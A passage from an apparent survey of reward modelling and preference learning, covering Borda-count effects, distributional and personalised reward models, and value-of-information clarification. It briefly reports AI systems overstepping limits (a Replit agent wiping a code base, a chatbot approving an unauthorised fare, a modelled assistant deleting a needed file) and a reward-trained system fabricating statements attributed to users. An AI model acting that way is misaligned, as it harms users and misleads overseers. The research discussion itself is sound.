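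Labellers' mistakes can reverse this result. Under noisy rationality, people make fewer mistakes when they feel strongly about a choice, so hurried labellers make fewer than the others. At β = 10, the train wins 50.6% of comparisons, but at β = 5 it wins only 48.4%, and the reward model scores the flight higher. Noisy choices therefore contain some information about how strongly people feel, which perfectly reliable choices do not.

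Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the Bradley-Terry method learns in general when the data have "hidden context". This means anything that affects the labels but that the reward model cannot see, such as the labeller's identity, her mood or the instructions she received. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of options, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score. The learned reward then ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another:

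BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ P(a preferred to b)

where the sum runs over the set A of options.

With two options, this is majority rule. A third can change the order of the first two. Suppose labellers also consider an unreliable flight that arrives early only half the time, so it is worth 0.5 to everybody. Leaving out each option's comparison with itself, which has no effect on the order, the averages are:

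| Option | Against train | Against flight | Against unreliable flight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Flight | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| Unreliable flight | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

The flight now scores highest, although the train beats each of the others in a direct vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. The change happens to favour the ticket with the higher average utility, but it depends on an option that is nobody's first choice.

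Labellers also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If all the patient ones claim to prefer the unreliable flight to the reliable one, the reliable flight's average falls to 0.45, and they get the train.

Unlike averaging, the Borda count needs no calibration between people. It uses the share of options that a labeller ranks below an option instead of her utility for it, so doubling her utilities has no effect. But it ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes advice that matters greatly to a minority.

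They also give conditions under which the learned ranking matches average utility. Roughly, people's deviations from the average must follow the same distribution for every option and be independent across options. The travel example violates the first condition because people disagree about the train but agree about the flight.

In general, no method can recover average utility from such comparisons. If the patient labellers valued a slow arrival at 0.99 instead of 0.9, they would make the same choice between the two tickets, but the train's average utility would be 0.7245, above the flight's.

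Standard gambles would supply the missing information. Suppose labellers compare the train with flights of every reliability from 0 to 1, each equally often. All of them prefer the train to flights below 0.4, 55% prefer it to flights between 0.4 and 0.9, and none prefer it to flights above 0.9. Labellers then choose the train in 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.675 of the comparisons, which equals its average utility on the 0-to-1 scale. The early interviews asked people about gambles, whereas labellers usually compare two finished answers.

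### Reward models that represent disagreement

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose gives each answer a distribution of utilities instead of one score. In one version, answer a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation s_a, and it beats answer b with probability

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utilities. Both versions describe how much the hidden context matters, so the spread can remain even with unlimited data. Chajewska and colleagues' distribution described uncertainty about one woman, which her answers could remove.

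They tested both versions on a dataset where labellers had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard applied. They used "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a language model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
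|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, all data | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, averse to risk | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced utilities, all data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced utilities, averse to risk | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model when they ranked answers by average utility, and did better only after the researchers penalised answers whose utilities were widely spread. In the travel example, this penalty would count against the train, which some people value at 0.9 and others at 0.4. The penalty protects people from answers that are bad by one standard, but it departs from the expected-utility rule, under which the spread makes no difference.

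The models reliably detected disagreement. In the first version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two datasets combined. A developer could treat a low figure as a sign that conflicting preferences have been combined into one score.

### Reward models for individual users

Most RLHF systems still learn one shared reward model, according to *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which describes a way to adjust a small part of the model using a few of a user's past comparisons. A common alternative to the shared model is to write each user's reward as a weighted sum

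r_u(x, y) = Σ w_{u,k} φ_k(x, y)

The scores φ_k, which might measure brevity or formality, are the same for every user, but each user has their own weights w_{u,k}. Chajewska and Koller's model also had shared parts and personal weights.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, add a distribution for each user and a prior from other users. Their method, VRF, works in three steps:

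1. Each of the user's past comparisons gives a normal distribution over her preferences. The method combines these, giving more influence to the more certain ones, just as an assistant can average a traveller's answer with the population mean.
2. It measures how close the result is to several typical preference patterns, which it has learned from the whole population. Closer patterns get larger weights.
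3. It reduces the influence of comparisons on which the patterns disagree, so that uncertain cases affect training less.

They tested VRF on three datasets by predicting which of two answers a user would prefer. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over users seen in training and new ones:

| Method | PersonalLLM, very diverse users | PersonalLLM, similar users | TL;DR | PRISM |
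|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled Bradley-Terry model | 90.4 | 94.7 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 91.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 92.9 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 92.6 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 96.6 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

The simple pooled model beat VPL, PAL and LoRe on PersonalLLM, even when users were very diverse. With very diverse users, a fourth personalised method, PReF, was 94.4% accurate for users in its training data but 81.1% accurate for new ones, while the pooled model scored about 90% for both groups. This can happen because a method that estimates each user's weights from scratch can get them wrong when it has only a few comparisons, while the pooled model still captures what users have in common.

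Variational preference learning (VPL) represents uncertainty by inferring a distribution for each user, yet it did worse than the pooled model on all three datasets. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its treating each user in isolation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets VPL's variance to zero during evaluation, so only the distribution's mean affects the predictions. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead reduces the influence of the user estimate when the evidence about that user is weak.

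The population prior contributed to VRF's success. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a standard bell curve, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.7% with the very diverse users and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM. Accuracy on PRISM fell more, to 58.2%, when the method no longer reduced the influence of uncertain cases.

VRF's advantage over the pooled model on PRISM was only 1.7 points. PRISM averages 5.7 conversations per user, which leaves little evidence about any one person. But VRF's stated probabilities were much more accurate. Its confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. An assistant that has to decide whether to ask the user needs accurate probabilities as well as correct guesses.

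### Language models that choose their questions

*What Broke & Why* explains that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces. A language model that never asks the user questions will therefore not learn to ask them from rewards alone. Researchers have begun to add an explicit method for choosing questions.

Many of these methods use expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from a language model's own predictions and reports substantial improvements over prompting alone in games of 20 Questions and in finding out users' preferences. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates a user's reply to each candidate question, has several language models answer the original query again, and picks the question after which their answers vary least. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification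 in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies information gain to agents that use software tools and need missing details from the user.

Choosing questions by information gain can favour ones that hardly affect the decision. Suppose nine in ten travellers are hurried and the rest are patient. Half want a window seat and half an aisle seat, and the wrong seat reduces utility by 0.01. Asking about the seat removes one bit of uncertainty, while asking about patience removes only 0.47 bits. But the seat question raises the user's expected utility by 0.005 and the patience question raises it by 0.02, so the patience question has the higher value of information.

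*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this older measure to language models. Its method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed model of the user, as AssistanceZero did for building houses. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to possible questions and estimates how good its response would be after each reply. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of reading and answering it.

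The first test used ambiguous questions from a dataset of 2,000. REVOIR gave more correct answers than versions that only prompted the language model to reason before acting. Methods based on information gain or an uncertainty threshold were about as accurate, but with one language model they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifications. When clarifications carried no penalty, REVOIR came second, so its advantage is saving the user's time. Choosing the best of many ordinary responses could also beat REVOIR, but only with up to two to four times as much text.

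The second test was a simulated kitchen, where the user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk:

| Method | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| Language model fine-tuned to ask questions | About 44% |
| REVOIR, new users, no examples | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, new users, with examples of other users | 56.0% |
| REVOIR, familiar users, with examples of other users | 58.8% |

With the examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. It also scored about six points higher on preferences satisfied than an assistant that always asked. The examples from other users acted as a prior and raised the result for new users by 6.5 points.

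More reasoning did not produce better questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions at its higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer. Language models simulated the users in both tests. In 72 of 89 cases checked from the first test, people agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could fail on problems like Boutilier's ring.

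Older statistical methods can do much of this preference learning with far fewer parameters. The questioning system of Bose and colleagues had about 12,000 parameters and outperformed a reinforcement learning system with 8 billion. The smaller system asked five questions about 15 possible criteria, of which a typical user cared about two to four. When two users answered the same question differently, it changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the larger system. Most of the benefit came from the learned correlations between preferences, and choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation. When the simulated users were more talkative, the reinforcement learning system learned to make up statements and attribute them to the users.

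It is less clear whether a language model can learn this skill. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to copy a Bayesian questioner and finds no comparable improvement on tasks left out of training. An assistant may therefore need to redo the calculation for each new kind of task.

Better tests may help settle the matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each request into an optimisation problem in which only a person knows some of the facts. A solver calculates how much regret each missing fact could cause, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. The benchmark also includes facts that make no difference to the plan, which a good assistant should not ask about.

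### Acting within the user's authority

An agent that acts for a user can do more than she authorised. Riedl and Desai mention an airline chatbot that approved a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider report that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's code base during a test run. Neither case shows which part of the training was at fault, but in both, someone else had to pay for or repair what the system did.

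Riedl and Desai think that current training makes overtly harmful plans less likely, because it teaches systems to refuse dangerous requests. It helps less with ordinary errands, where the right action depends on circumstances. For example, an instruction to buy eggs at the best price becomes ambiguous when bird flu makes them scarce and expensive.

REVOIR is one method for deciding when to check with the user. When the user could correct a response afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while every other method needed more. Such corrections resemble the veto in the off-switch game. They work for a draft or a refundable ticket but come too late for a deleted file.

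Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, likewise weigh the stakes of a decision against the user's effort. Suppose deleting a file raises the user's utility by 0.1 if she no longer needs it and lowers it by 1 if she does, and answering a question lowers it by 0.02. If the chance that she needs the file is 5%, asking first has an expected utility of 0.075, and deleting without asking has 0.045. But an assistant that underestimates the chance as 1% calculates 0.079 for asking and 0.089 for deleting, so it deletes the file. A rule that requires permission for every deletion doesn't depend on this estimate, but the user would have to approve about 95 harmless deletions for every five harmful ones she prevented.
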